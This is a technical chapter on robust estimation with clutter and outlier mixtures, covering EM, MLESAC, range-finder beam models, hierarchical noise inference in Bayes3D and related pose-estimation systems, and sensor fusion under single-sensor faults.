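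All five distributions in the first table are symmetric and centred on the prediction, so their tails don't reflect where bad readings tend to fall. If the designer knows this, for instance that they tend to fall at the sensor's maximum range, a separate component for clutter can use that knowledge.

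## Adding a mixture component for clutter

Adding a clutter component gives the likelihood two parts, one for readings from the wall and one for readings caused by anything the scene model leaves out. This is Huber's contamination model with a specific density in place of the arbitrary $H$.

### The Gaussian-uniform mixture

The simplest clutter density is flat over the sensor's range $V$. If $\epsilon$ is the outlier probability, the likelihood of a reading $x$ from a wall at distance $d$ is

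$$p(x\mid d) = (1-\epsilon)\,\mathcal N(x;\,d,\sigma^2) + \frac{\epsilon}{V}.$$

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular reading is clutter, which is the clutter term's share of the total:

$$c(x) = \frac{\epsilon/V}{(1-\epsilon)\,\mathcal N(x;\,d,\sigma^2) + \epsilon/V}.$$

This probability reaches one half where the two terms are equal, at a residual of

$$|x-d| = \sigma\sqrt{2\log\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,V}{\epsilon\,\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}}.$$

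In the wall example, $\sigma = 0.05$ m, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and the range is 0 to 10 m. The clutter term is 0.01 per metre everywhere, and the Gaussian term is 7.18 per metre at its centre, 718 times as large. A reading more than about $3.6\sigma$ (0.18 m) from the wall is therefore more likely to be clutter than not. For the 5.00 m reading, the probability of clutter is within about $10^{-778}$ of 1. The estimate is 2.0025 m, the average of the four good readings, with a standard deviation of $0.05/\sqrt4 = 0.025$ m. The plain Gaussian gave a standard deviation of 0.022 m because it counted all five readings.

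A clutter reading, however far off, lowers the log-likelihood by at most 6.6 compared with a perfect reading. The threshold depends only weakly on the outlier probability $\epsilon$, which sits inside a logarithm and a square root. Raising $\epsilon$ from 0.001 to 0.5 lowers the threshold from 24 cm to 15 cm, so a rough guess for $\epsilon$ is often enough.

As with the Student-t, the MAP estimate is a weighted average, here with weight $1-c(x)$ for each reading. The mixture ignores gross errors almost completely, but moderate errors affect it more than they affect the Student-t. With these settings, a reading's influence peaks at 2.67, at three noise scales, compared with a maximum of 1.25 for the Student-t with $\nu=4$. If the fifth reading had been 2.15 m, it would have moved the estimate by 29 mm, almost as far as under a plain Gaussian. The Student-t limited that shift to 13 mm. A designer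 who expects both moderate and gross errors can use a Student-t for the inliers and a uniform density for the clutter.

The likelihood has a second peak at 5.00 m, which corresponds to treating the other four readings as clutter. The main peak is about $3\times10^8$ times higher, compared with $10^{22}$ times for the Student-t. An algorithm that alternately recomputes the weights and the average will end at 5.00 m if it starts beyond about 3.5 m.

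### Learning the weight and the noise scale

If the designer does not know $\epsilon$ and $\sigma$, the program can estimate them from the same readings with expectation-maximisation (EM). The difficulty is circular, since estimating the parameters would be easy if the program knew which readings were clutter, and it needs the parameters to find that out. EM alternates between the two problems. The expectation step computes the probability $h_i = 1-c(x_i)$ that each reading came from the wall, using the current parameters. The maximisation step then treats these probabilities as fractional counts:

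$$\epsilon = 1-\frac1n\sum_i h_i, \qquad d = \frac{\sum_i h_i x_i}{\sum_i h_i}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{\sum_i h_i (x_i-d)^2}{\sum_i h_i}.$$

Each round of EM maximises a lower bound that touches the log-likelihood at the current parameters, so the likelihood never falls. EM starts from the median of the wall data, 2.01 m, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.05$ m, and converges to an outlier probability of 0.20 and a noise scale of 0.015 m. Both values are sensible, since one reading in five is bad and the good ones agree to within about 2 cm.

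Starting from the average, 2.602 m, instead makes the estimate of $d$ converge on a single reading, 2.02 m. All five readings are initially more than 11 noise scales from the average, so every $h_i$ is tiny, but the 2.02 m reading is the nearest and its $h_i$ is by far the largest. The next estimate is 2.019 m, with a noise scale of 3 mm. After one more round the noise scale is 1.6 mm, and it keeps shrinking towards zero.

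The likelihood itself causes this collapse. If a Gaussian is centred exactly on one reading, its density there grows without limit as $\sigma$ shrinks, while the clutter term keeps the other readings from driving the likelihood to zero. The likelihood is therefore unbounded, and the useful answer is only a local maximum. For these data, the bad solution overtakes the good one only when $\sigma$ is below about 6 nanometres, but real sensors round their readings, and repeated values make collapse easier. If the second reading had been 2.00 m like the first, the crossover would have been at about 0.05 mm. A lower limit on $\sigma$, set no finer than the sensor's resolution, prevents collapse, as does a prior that makes very small noise scales improbable.

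### Matching points between photographs

Image matching needs good starting points because most of its data may be wrong. To work out how a camera moved between two photographs, a program finds corner-like points in each and pairs those that look alike. The correct pairs all obey one geometric relation. For a flat scene, this is a projectivity, which maps every point in one image to a point in the other. Four pairs determine it. For a general scene, the relation is the fundamental matrix, which restricts each point's partner to a line. The program can compute this matrix from seven pairs. Repeated texture and chance resemblance produce enough false pairs to make a least-squares fit useless.

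The standard remedy, RANSAC (random sample consensus), repeatedly picks a minimal set of pairs at random, computes the relation they imply, and counts how many of the other pairs agree with it to within a threshold. It keeps the relation with the highest count. If half the pairs are false, a random set of seven has a 1 in 128 chance of containing no false pairs, so about 380 tries give a 95% chance of drawing at least one clean set, compared with 47 tries for sets of four.

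*MLESAC* (Torr and Zisserman, 2000) keeps RANSAC's random sampling but changes the score. RANSAC scores every pair inside the threshold equally, so with a wide threshold many relations tie, including poor ones. MLESAC scores each relation by its likelihood under a Gaussian-uniform mixture, which rewards close agreement and limits the penalty for a false pair. The width of the uniform component comes from the search window for a partner. For each candidate relation, EM estimates the share of correct pairs, starting from one half and usually converging in two or three rounds. The noise scale stays fixed, so the collapse described above cannot occur.

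The program then refines the best relation with every pair still included. A pair that looked false at first can become an inlier as the estimate improves, and the program can replace a point's false partner with a better one from its list of candidates.

On synthetic data with Gaussian noise of one pixel, replacing RANSAC with MLESAC reduced the error variance for a projectivity from 1.43 to 0.64 before refinement. For the fundamental matrix, the improvement was 5–10%. A simpler score, which uses each pair's squared error up to a fixed limit, did almost as well with no extra computation. Most of the gain therefore came from grading the inliers by how well they fit, and estimating the mixture weight added little. Torr and Zisserman recommend choosing between the two scores based on whether speed or accuracy matters more. The inlier noise in these tests was Gaussian, as the model assumes,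 so the results provide little evidence about what happens when that assumption is wrong. In *AMLESAC*, Konouchine, Gaganov and Veznevets removed one of the fixed settings by estimating the noise scale along with the outlier share.

### The beam model of a range finder

A uniform density is a crude description of clutter when the designer knows what causes it. For range finders, the roboticists Sebastian Thrun, Wolfram Burgard and Dieter Fox described a mixture with four causes. Let $z^*$ be the distance at which the map predicts an echo, and $z_{\max}$ the longest range the sensor can report. The likelihood of a reading $z$ is

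$$p(z) = w_{\text{hit}}\,p_{\text{hit}}(z) + w_{\text{short}}\,p_{\text{short}}(z) + w_{\max}\,p_{\max}(z) + w_{\text{rand}}\,p_{\text{rand}}(z),$$

with weights that add up to 1. The table gives each density and what typically causes such a reading. The people, furniture and glass come from course slides by the University of Washington (2023). The last column shows how the model explains a sample reading when the map puts the wall at 2.00 m, with weights of 0.80, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 in the order above, $\lambda = 0.5$ per metre, $\sigma = 0.05$ m and $z_{\max} = 10$ m.

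| Cause | Density | Typical origin | Sample reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Gaussian around $z^*$, cut off at $0$ and $z_{\max}$ | Echo from the mapped object | 2.00 m: 99.5% hit |
| Short | $\lambda e^{-\lambda z}/(1-e^{-\lambda z^*})$ for $0 \le z \le z^*$ | Person or furniture missing from the map | 1.20 m: 90% short, 10% random |
| Maximum | All probability at exactly $z_{\max}$ | No echo, because of glass, total reflection or a black surface | 10.00 m: nearly 100% maximum |
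| Random | $1/z_{\max}$ | Cross-talk between sensors, phantom sonar echoes | 5.00 m: nearly 100% random |

The short component falls with distance because the sensor reports only the nearest object. It can measure the farther of two people only when that person is present and the nearer one is absent. The component is zero beyond $z^*$ because an object behind the wall cannot return an echo.

Suppose two readings are 2 m and two are 5 m. The symmetric noise models of the previous section support both distances equally. With the settings above, the beam model favours a wall at 5 m by about 25 to 1, because a person in front of the wall could have caused the short readings. If the wall were at 2 m, the long readings would have to be random errors, which are rarer.

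To learn the weights, an engineer drives the robot through a mapped building, records readings at known positions, and runs EM on them. The expectation step divides each reading among the four causes, as in the table. The new weight of each cause is its average share. The new $\sigma^2$ is the average squared residual, weighted by each reading's share of "hit". The new $\lambda$ is the total share of "short" divided by the sum of the readings weighted by those shares. This usual formula for $\lambda$ is approximate because it ignores the cut-off at $z^*$.

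*A Rigorously Bayesian Beam Model and an Adaptive Full Scan Model* derives the short component from explicit assumptions. The number $n$ of unmapped objects along the beam has probability $(1-p)\,p^n$, and each object is equally likely to be anywhere within the sensor's range. Averaging over their number and positions gives the probability that at least one object blocks the view of the wall:

$$p' = \frac{u\,p}{1-(1-u)\,p}, \qquad u = \frac{z^*}{z_{\max}}.$$

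With $p = 0.8$ and a maximum range of 10 m, this is 44% for a wall at 2 m and 67% for one at 5 m. Thrun's model gives the short component a fixed weight, so it does not capture this dependence. The derivation also gives the density of short readings:

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)}{z_{\max}\bigl[1-(1-z/z_{\max})\,p\bigr]^2}, \qquad 0 \le z \le z^*.$$

The density of short readings falls roughly as an inverse square instead of exponentially. The single parameter $p$ determines both the total probability of a short reading and how quickly the density falls, so the model needs one fewer parameter than Thrun's. The same paper keeps the Gaussian for ordinary hits, since the other components handle obstructions and failures. It also gives a version of EM that puts priors on the parameters, because maximum likelihood tends to overfit.

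### Leaving the clutter density unspecified

All these mixtures need a density for the clutter. A related method tries to avoid that choice as well as the choice of outlier probability. Like the robust losses for noisy labels, it deals only with corrupted training samples. Karakulev, Zachariah and Singh (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Learning using Latent Bernoulli Variables*, attach to each training sample a hidden variable that is 1 if the sample is clean and 0 if it is corrupted. A clean sample contributes its likelihood $p_i$ to the total, and a corrupted one drops out. Training alternates between estimating the probability $\pi_i$ that each sample is clean and fitting the model with those probabilities as weights. The corruption rate is 1 minus the average weight, so nobody has to set it in advance. The weights satisfy

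$$\pi_i = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,p_i}{(1-\epsilon)\,p_i + \epsilon}, \qquad \epsilon = 1 - \frac1n\sum_j \pi_j.$$

This is the mixture formula with a clutter density of 1, because leaving a sample out of the product is the same as multiplying by 1. For continuous data, the meaning of that density depends on the units. With the wall at 2.0025 m and distances in metres, the equations give a reasonable corruption rate of 0.23. With distances in millimetres, every $p_i$ is a thousand times smaller, and the only solutions are to trust all five readings or none. A designer who applies this method to sensor data should therefore choose the clutter density explicitly.

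Karakulev and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 after changing 45% of the training labels to a particular wrong class. Accuracy on clean test images was 89.1%, compared with 52.3% for ordinary training and 72.5% for the best of five other robust methods, most of which were given the true corruption rate. With another pattern of wrong labels at the same rate, one of the other methods did slightly better, at 77.8% against 77.0%. On CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, each pass through the data took about 19% longer than in ordinary training, while methods that train two networks in parallel took about twice as long.

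Large networks can memorise wrong labels, a problem that does not arise in the wall example. A memorised sample looks clean because the model fits it perfectly. To prevent this, the method removes samples with low $\pi_i$ altogether when accuracy on held-out data falls. It sets the cut-off so that, by its own estimate, at most 5% of the corrupted samples remain. The noise scale can also collapse, as in EM. When the team estimated a covariance matrix from 50 points, they had to require that at least 35 count as clean, which brought back the assumed limit on corruption that the method was meant to avoid.

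### Wrong assumptions about the clutter

A uniform component protects the estimate only within its support. Suppose the designer sets the support to 0–10 m because past readings all fell in that range, and the sensor then returns four good readings near 2 m and a faulty one of 12.00 m. The clutter density at 12 m is zero, so the faulty reading can only be treated as a hit. The other four can be treated as clutter, with a penalty of 6.6 each. With a flat prior that allows walls beyond 10 m, the estimate jumps to 12.00 m, which is worse than the average of the five readings. Stretching the support to cover every reading avoids the jump, but the clutter density then depends on the most extreme reading. It is safer to take the support from the hardware's limits or, as in MLESAC, from the search window, and to reject any value outside it as invalid.

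Like Huber's model, the mixture treats bad readings as independent, but a mirror can produce several closely agreeing readings of a phantom wall. Each reading that agrees with a hypothesis multiplies the likelihood of that hypothesis by up to 718, compared with treating the reading as clutter. With four readings from the real wall and three from the phantom, the posterior gives the real wall more than 99%, but if just one of those four had come from the phantom instead, it would give the phantom more than 99%. The model is similarly overconfident when one person blocks several neighbouring beams.

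An adversary who knows the clean sample can place false readings where they shift the mixture's estimate most. For the wall, the best position is about 3.3 noise scales to one side, just inside the threshold. If a tenth of the readings are false, this moves the estimate by 0.3 noise scales, or 1.5 cm. That is nearly three posterior standard deviations with 100 readings and about nine with 1,000, because the shift stays the same while the posterior narrows.

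A minority of readings cannot move the average far without increasing the spread, and in this attack the variance would be almost twice the value expected from $\sigma$. Zhang and Singer (2026), in *Robust Moment-Based Estimation via Spectral Gradient Reweighting*, apply this principle in many dimensions. They look for directions in which the data vary too much and reduce the weight of the observations responsible. Under their assumptions about the clean data, each update multiplies the remaining error by $\sqrt{\epsilon/(1-2\epsilon)}$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest fraction the adversary may replace, and adds a fixed remainder. The factor is 0.35 when $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and reaches 1 when $\epsilon$ is one third, where the guarantee ends. The wall program could use the same check only if $\sigma$ were known independently. If it estimated $\sigma$ from the attacked readings, the estimate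 would rise to match the extra spread, as if the sensor were noisier.

### Rejecting clutter without missing obstacles

Whether a reading counts as clutter depends on what the scene model contains. A person standing 1.20 m from a robot, in front of a wall at 2.00 m, is clutter to a program that only estimates the robot's position on a map. The beam model attributes the person's echo to clutter, which improves the position estimate. But if the program that steers the robot uses the same scene estimate, it will treat the 2 m to the wall as clear floor. Making the mixture better at ignoring unexpected objects also makes it more likely to leave the person out of the scene estimate.

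One solution is to include the unexpected objects in the scene and estimate their positions too. *A Rigorously Bayesian Beam Model and an Adaptive Full Scan Model* notes that this is often infeasible, because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of independent unknowns. Its own model averages over the objects' positions instead of estimating them. The paper also cites 1999 work by Fox and colleagues, which found that sensor models of this kind work reliably when something occasionally blocks the sensor, but not when more than half the readings are corrupted. Discarding suspect readings before estimating the position works better in crowds, but it loses the information about where the people are.

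A compromise that takes less computation is to keep the readings that the mixture rejects and test whether they agree with one another. Repeated readings of 1.20 m could be independent clutter, spread evenly over 10 m with $\epsilon = 0.1$, or they could come from a new object at an unknown distance that blocks the beam. The likelihood ratio in favour of the object is 10 to 1 after one such reading, about 4,600 to 1 after two identical readings, and 2.7 million to 1 after three. Even if the prior odds of an object were one in a million, three matching readings would make its presence more likely than not.

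The robot can brake before the third reading. If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as stopping for nothing, the robot should stop as soon as the odds of an object exceed 1 in 1,000, and after two readings the odds are already about 1 in 220. The threshold for braking can therefore be far lower than the threshold for adding an object to the map, and neither needs to equal the mixture's cut-off for clutter.

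These odds depend on false readings rarely agreeing, but a dirty lens or a reflection can return the same wrong distance many times in a row. Changing $\epsilon$ does not help much, because a repeated false reading and a small real object can produce identical data in a single beam. Telling them apart takes other evidence, such as a second sensor with different faults, or a change of viewpoint, after which a real object should still be in the same place.

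## Inferring the noise level together with the scene

For the wall program, EM estimated a single best value for the outlier probability and one for the noise scale, and from a bad starting point the noise scale collapsed towards zero. A hierarchical model instead puts a prior on each parameter, infers both together with the scene, and averages over their possible values. It can then adapt its noise level to each new dataset.

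### One model for good and bad days

Suppose an engineer tuned the wall program's mixture in clear weather, with $\sigma = 0.05$ m, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and clutter spread over 10 m. In heavy rain, the same wall returns readings of 1.70, 1.76, 2.02, 2.21 and 2.36 m. They average 2.01 m, so together they are still informative, but they scatter by about 25 cm. Because $\sigma$ is fixed at 5 cm, the program treats the two readings that lie close together as hits and the other three as clutter, instead of treating all five as poor measurements of one wall. It puts about 83% of the posterior in a narrow peak at 1.73 m.

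Raising $\sigma$ to 0.25 m solves the problem for that day and increases the highest likelihood by a factor of about 13,000. But on the original wall data, the same change lowers the likelihood by a factor of about 500 and widens the posterior from 2.5 cm to 12.5 cm, so no single value of $\sigma$ suits both days.

With priors on the noise parameters, the posterior for the scene is

$$p(s\mid x) \;\propto\; p(s)\iint p(\sigma)\,p(\epsilon)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i\mid s,\sigma,\epsilon)\;d\sigma\,d\epsilon .$$

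We place uniform priors on $\epsilon$, between 0 and 1, and on $\sigma$, between 0 and 0.5 m. The rainy readings then give a main peak at 2.01 m with a standard deviation of roughly 15 cm, and the original ones give a main peak at 2.00 m with a standard deviation of 2.5 cm. The program needs no input indicating which day the readings came from.

The effect is easiest to see without the clutter term. If $S(s)$ is the sum of squared residuals for scene $s$, averaging a Gaussian likelihood over a wide uniform prior on $\sigma$ gives

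$$p(x\mid s)\;\propto\;\int_0^\infty \sigma^{-n}\,e^{-S(s)/2\sigma^2}\,d\sigma\;\propto\;S(s)^{-(n-1)/2}.$$

When the noise level is inferred, the relative likelihood of two scenes depends only on the ratio of their sums of squared residuals. If these sums differ by 1% over 1,000 pixels, the odds are about 150 to 1 for the better-fitting scene, whether the image is clean or noisy. A fixed noise scale gives roughly the same odds when it is correct, but about $10^{54}$ to 1 when it is five times too small and 1.2 to 1 when it is five times too large.

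Averaging also prevents most of the collapse that affected EM, because the likelihood's spike at $\sigma = 0$ is so narrow that it holds almost no probability. But if two readings are identical, the integral diverges at $\sigma = 0$, so the model still needs a lower limit on $\sigma$.

### Bayes3D

Gothoskar, Ghavami and colleagues (2023), in *Bayes3D*, applied this idea to depth images, in which every pixel records a distance. Their system finds known objects on a table. It assumes that an image arises as follows:

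1. Uniform distributions determine each object's type, the face it rests on, and its position and rotation on the table. The camera's distance and angles are also uniform within fixed limits.
2. A graphics engine renders the depth image of this scene, and the program converts it to $N$ points in space, $y_1,\dots,y_N$.
3. The outlier probability $\epsilon$ comes from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and the noise scale $\sigma$ from one between 0 and $\sigma_{\max}$.
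4. Each observed point $\tilde y_i$ is an outlier with probability $\epsilon$, in which case it may lie anywhere in the visible volume $V$. Otherwise it is a randomly chosen rendered point with Gaussian noise added to each coordinate.

The likelihood is therefore a Gaussian-uniform mixture in three dimensions:

$$p(\tilde y\mid y,\epsilon,\sigma)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\left[\frac{\epsilon}{V}+\frac{1-\epsilon}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathcal N(\tilde y_i;\,y_j,\,\sigma^2 I)\right].$$

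The first term is the density of an outlier. The second averages over all rendered points, because the model doesn't assume that an observed pixel corresponds to the rendered pixel in the same place. A point shifted slightly along a surface therefore still fits well. If the rendered points densely cover a flat surface of area $A$, the average is about $1/(A\,\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$ for an observed point on that surface. With $A = 1$ m², $V = 1$ m³ and $\sigma = 5$ mm, this is 80 times the outlier density. Doubling $\sigma$ allows points farther from the surface to fit, but halves the density for those that already fit well. This trade-off makes it possible to infer $\sigma$ from the image.

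Gothoskar and colleagues' formula for the joint density of the noise parameters and the image begins with the factor $\sigma/\sigma_{\max}$. This should be $1/\sigma_{\max}$, the density of a uniform prior on $\sigma$ (the density of $\epsilon$ is 1). It is probably a misprint, since the paper's own algorithm draws $\sigma$ uniformly. A program that used the printed factor would have a prior favouring a scale of 1 cm over one of 1 mm by 10 to 1. That would hardly matter with thousands of pixels, each of which affects the likelihood, but it could shift the result when there are only a few measurements.

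### Starting with most pixels as outliers

The number of possible scenes grows rapidly with the number of objects, so Bayes3D adds the objects one at a time. It uses sequential Monte Carlo, which carries a set of weighted guesses, called particles, through a series of related problems. The first problem has one object in the scene, the second has two, and so on up to the true number, which the program receives as input.

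When the model contains only one object, the pixels showing the others are unexplained, so the inferred outlier probability and noise scale start high. Suppose three objects cover 20%, 15% and 10% of a 10,000-pixel image, and the table covers the rest. If it is clear which $m$ of the $N$ pixels are outliers, the posterior mean of $\epsilon$ is $(m+1)/(N+2)$, which is about 0.25 after the first object is added, 0.10 after the second, and close to zero after the third.

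Fixing $\epsilon$ at a low value would distort the early stages. With the densities above, explaining one more pixel raises the log-likelihood by 5.5 when $\epsilon$ is 0.25, but by 9.0 when it is 0.01. The likelihood would then strongly favor covering pixels that belong to the other objects with the first one, even if this moved it away from its true position.

To place each object, the program divides the possible positions, rotations and noise settings into coarse cells, scores them all in parallel on a graphics processor, picks a cell with probability proportional to its score, and subdivides it. A large noise scale helps too, because the position tested in a coarse cell seldom fits exactly. For speed, the program compares each observed point only with rendered points from nearby pixels. Gothoskar and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces a small bias. They report that the program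 can track a camera at over 100 frames per second on 25 × 25 pixel synthetic images, with position errors of 1–7 mm.

### What the Bayes3D tests showed

In one experiment, Gothoskar and colleagues tested the noise priors directly by having the program identify which of 19 synthetic objects appeared in a corrupted depth image, averaging over the object's pose. They compared the full model with versions whose noise parameters they fixed at values from small to large. When the images were very noisy, a version that assumed little noise misidentified more objects than the full model. This supports inferring the noise, but the results appear only as shaded tables of which objects the program confused, with no accuracy figure. The tables compare the full model only with a low-noise setting, so they don't show how much it improves on a well-chosen intermediate setting.

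The paper's comparisons with neural networks test something else. In one, Bayes3D and a convolutional network estimated the rotation of a mug whose handle was sometimes out of sight. In the other, they judged whether the object partly hidden behind a cracker box was a hammer or a dumbbell. Bayes3D matched or beat the networks with much less training data, and its models took up 16 KB, compared with 27.9 MB and 12.6 MB for the two networks. Bayes3D also kept its accuracy on "out-of-distribution" images, where the networks did worse.

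For the hammer and dumbbell, "out-of-distribution" meant that Gaussian noise had shifted the object's pose, while the depth sensor worked as before. Such a shift is difficult for a network trained only on objects in certain positions, but Bayes3D's prior covers the whole table, and its renderer can draw the object anywhere on it. The test therefore supports using an explicit 3D scene model but provides little evidence about resistance to fog or faulty pixels. The paper doesn't define the corresponding test set for the mug.

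### Inferred and hand-set tolerances in related systems

The CAPTCHA reader that Mansinghka and colleagues built in 2013 already inferred its tolerance, which was the width of its Gaussian likelihood, using a Gamma(1,1) prior that has mean 1 and favours small values. The program also inferred how much to blur each letter and the whole rendered image. A wrongly placed letter could stay blurred until the program found its position and identity, and then become sharp. In five runs with a sharp, deterministic renderer, the search got stuck on wrong readings, while the version with inferred blur and tolerance escaped many of them. Mansinghka and colleagues compare this to annealing, in which a search gradually becomes less tolerant of poor fits, except that here the posterior determines the schedule.

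Their program also blurred the observed image by an inferred amount, which is riskier because enough blur on both images makes any two look alike. Only the prior, which caps the blur and favours small amounts, prevents the program from blurring away the evidence.

Later systems often fixed these settings. *3DP3* (Gothoskar, Cusumano-Towner et al., 2021) used much the same mixture as Bayes3D, but kept the outlier weight constant and replaced the Gaussian around each rendered point with a ball of fixed radius. The ball made the likelihood about ten times faster to compute. On 2,949 real images of household objects, 3DP3 refined poses estimated by the neural network DenseFusion. It placed more instances within 5 mm of the truth than DenseFusion did for 17 of 21 object types, and fewer for three. For the bowl, the share rose from 50% to 93%. A version that ignored contact between objects also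 usually beat DenseFusion, so much of the gain came from comparing the rendering with the depth image.

Zhou, Gothoskar and colleagues (2023), in *3D Neural Embedding Likelihood*, added colour to this model through learned features that match pixels to points on an object's surface. They again chose the outlier weight, clutter volume and radius by hand. Their system used the same pretrained networks as an earlier method, SurfEMB, but raised average recall, which measures how often the estimated poses are close enough to the truth, from 80.00% to 84.85%. It also made fewer than half as many large errors. Average recall was 50.85% when the likelihood used only colour and 61.57% when it used only depth. On two further datasets, with nearly the same settings, the gain over SurfEMB shrank to 2.7 and 0.7 points.

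*GRIP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) also uses a fixed tolerance, but its score is not strictly a likelihood. A neural network proposes where objects might be, and GRIP then tests poses by counting how many rendered points lie within 5 mm of an observed one. This geometric evidence makes up 80% of the total score, and the network's proposals make up the other 20%. The "adversarial" conditions in the tests were darkness, a single lamp and clutter, not inputs chosen to fool the system. Averaged over 15 objects, GRIP scored 0.61 in normal light and 0.53 in altered light, compared with 0.43 and 0.41 for PoseCNN, a neural method with geometric refinement. GRIP was better in both conditions but lost more of its accuracy when the light changed.

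These fixed settings worked on the benchmarks their designers chose them for. None of the three studies compared fixed and inferred settings at different levels of depth noise, so the small Bayes3D ablation remains the most direct evidence in this line of work.

*GenMatter* (Li, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes moving scenes as many small Gaussian patches of matter and infers a separate spread for each patch's position and velocity. It still takes its prior for the velocity spreads from motion statistics computed once per dataset, and it has no separate clutter component. *Infer3D* (2026) instead treats rendering parameters as unknowns and searches for the scene and parameters that together best explain an unfamiliar image. This keeps systematic changes in appearance out of the noise term.

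### How widely to share a noise parameter

Bayes3D has one $\epsilon$ and one $\sigma$ for the whole image. Thousands of pixels then help to estimate each, but the model can't represent an image that is clean in one region and noisy in another. Suppose 900 of 1,000 pixels have a noise scale of 1 cm and 100 behind a smear on the lens have one of 10 cm. A shared Gaussian scale settles at

$$\sqrt{0.9\times 1^2 + 0.1\times 10^2} = 3.3\ \text{cm}.$$

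The stated uncertainty is then about three times too wide for a wall that fills the image and three times too narrow for a small object visible only through the smear, which is the more dangerous error.

At the other extreme, each pixel can have its own scale. A single residual provides little information about its scale, so the estimate depends mostly on the prior. A Gamma prior on the precision gives the Student-t likelihood from earlier. To combine the two levels, we can set the variance of pixel $i$ in sensor $k$ to $\sigma_k^2/\lambda_i$, where $\sigma_k$ adapts to the sensor's general condition in that frame and $\lambda_i$ accounts for individual bad pixels.

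Sometimes the sensor also reports its own expected error, as stereo cameras can when their accuracy falls with distance. Sun, Kabán and Raychaudhury (2007), in *Robust Mixtures in the Presence of Measurement Errors*, faced this problem in astronomy, where they wanted to find unusual quasars without mistaking poor measurements for unusual objects. In their model, a data point $t_n$ from group $k$ has the distribution

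$$t_n \sim \mathcal N\!\left(\mu_k,\; \frac{\Sigma_k}{u_n} + S_n\right).$$

$S_n$ is the recorded measurement variance, $\Sigma_k$ the group's ordinary spread, and $u_n$ an unknown scale for that point alone. If a point lies far from the group, a large recorded error can explain the distance, but a small one leads to a low $u_n$, which marks the point as an outlier. If the recorded error is too small, $u_n$ can compensate and keep the estimate of the group sound, though the point may then look unusual only because its error bar was wrong.

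For a machine with several sensors, a separate scale for each sensor in each frame is a sensible starting point. If all the sensors in a frame shared one scale, fog that affected the lidar would make the radar look unreliable too. A scale fixed for each sensor across all frames would bring back the problem of the rainy day, because it would be too small for bad weather or too large for good weather.

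### Two sensors that disagree

Suppose a stereo camera measures the wall at 2.00 m with a noise scale of 0.05 m. Fog has disturbed the lidar, which returns 2.60 m, and its nominal scale is 0.02 m. With these scales fixed, the estimate weights each reading by the inverse of its variance:

$$\hat d = \frac{2.00/0.05^2 + 2.60/0.02^2}{1/0.05^2 + 1/0.02^2} = \frac{800+6500}{400+2500} = 2.52\ \text{m}.$$

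The posterior standard deviation is 1.9 cm, although the readings differ by 11 times what the two scales predict. The estimate is 52 cm from the true distance.

If the program infers both noise scales, it can explain the disagreement in two ways: the wall is near 2.00 m and the lidar is noisy, or the wall is near 2.60 m and the camera is noisy. If both scales have the same prior, uniform in the logarithm of the scale between 1 cm and 1 m, the posterior has two equal peaks, each about 11 times as high as the density midway between them. A program that had to report one distance would then have no basis for choosing between the peaks.

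Priors centred on the nominal scales break the tie, but they may favour the wrong answer. The table shows the approximate odds when each sensor has Student-t noise with its nominal scale and the prior on the wall's distance is flat.

| Evidence and noise model | Favoured distance | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and lidar, both with $\nu=4$ | 2.60 m | 30 to 1 |
| Camera with $\nu=4$, lidar with $\nu=1$ | 2.00 m | 16 to 1 |
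| Camera, lidar and a radar reading of 2.05 m (nominal scale 0.10 m), all with $\nu=4$ | 2.00 m | 5 to 1 |

In the first row, the program favors the lidar because it is more accurate than the camera when both sensors are working normally. An error of 60 cm is 30 times the nominal scale for the lidar but only 12 times for the camera, so the program assigns a higher probability to the camera having failed. The second row uses the knowledge that this lidar fails badly more often than the camera does, for instance because a separate sensor has detected fog. In the third row, even an imprecise radar reverses the decision, provided its errors are independent of the lidar's.

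More lidar beams would help only if the fog scattered their readings, because the spread would then raise the inferred lidar scale. If the fog shifted every beam by the same 60 cm, the inferred scale would stay small.

### One faulty source in a fusion network

Neural networks that combine a camera with a lidar face the same problem, but they usually have no explicit noise scales. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, analysed it with a small linear model. The quantity to predict is $y = \beta_1 z_1 + \beta_2 z_2 + \beta_3 z_3$. Only the first sensor measures $z_1$, only the second measures $z_2$, and both measure $z_3$. The model may take a share $g_1$ of the last term from the first sensor and $g_2$ from the second. Every split with $g_1 + g_2 = \beta_3$ is perfect on clean data, so clean training data can't determine which is best. If noise of variance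 $\tau^2$ then affects every value from sensor $i$ alone, the expected squared error is

$$\tau^2\left(\beta_i^2 + g_i^2\right).$$

When $\beta_1 = 1$, $\beta_2 = 2$ and $\beta_3 = 3$, a model that takes all of $z_3$ from the second sensor has an error of $13\tau^2$ if that sensor is faulty. An even split, which is best when noise affects both sensors at once, reduces the worst-case error to $6.25\tau^2$. Setting $g_1 = 2$ and $g_2 = 1$ protects best against a single fault, and a fault in either sensor then causes an error of $5\tau^2$. The model should rely less on a sensor for shared information if it already depends heavily on that sensor for something else.

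Kim and Ghosh then tested AVOD, a network that detects cars in 3D from camera and lidar data, on KITTI. They added strong Gaussian noise to one sensor at a time and recorded the lower of the two scores. They trained some networks on a mixture of clean and noisy data, with the noise either on both sensors at once or on whichever single sensor caused the larger loss. Another network used a new fusion layer that learns which features of the two sensors to mix, whereas the original averages them. The table gives average precision, in per cent, for easy and moderately difficult cars.

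| Network and training data | Easy, clean | Easy, worst single fault | Moderate, clean | Moderate, worst single fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, clean data | 76.41 | 47.41 | 72.74 | 41.84 |
| Averaging, noise on both sensors | 75.96 | 61.53 | 66.68 | 52.72 |
| Averaging, noise on one sensor | 76.28 | 71.65 | 67.10 | 62.14 |
| New fusion layer, clean data | 77.79 | 61.97 | 67.69 | 53.95 |

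Having a second, undamaged sensor gave the ordinary network little protection. Training with single faults recovered most of the loss on easy cars, and the new layer alone recovered about half. The drop in score on clean data was more than five points for moderately difficult cars, although Kim and Ghosh describe the drop on clean data as minor. The networks were also trained on the same kind of noise used in the test, so the scores don't show how they would handle a fault that hadn't been simulated.

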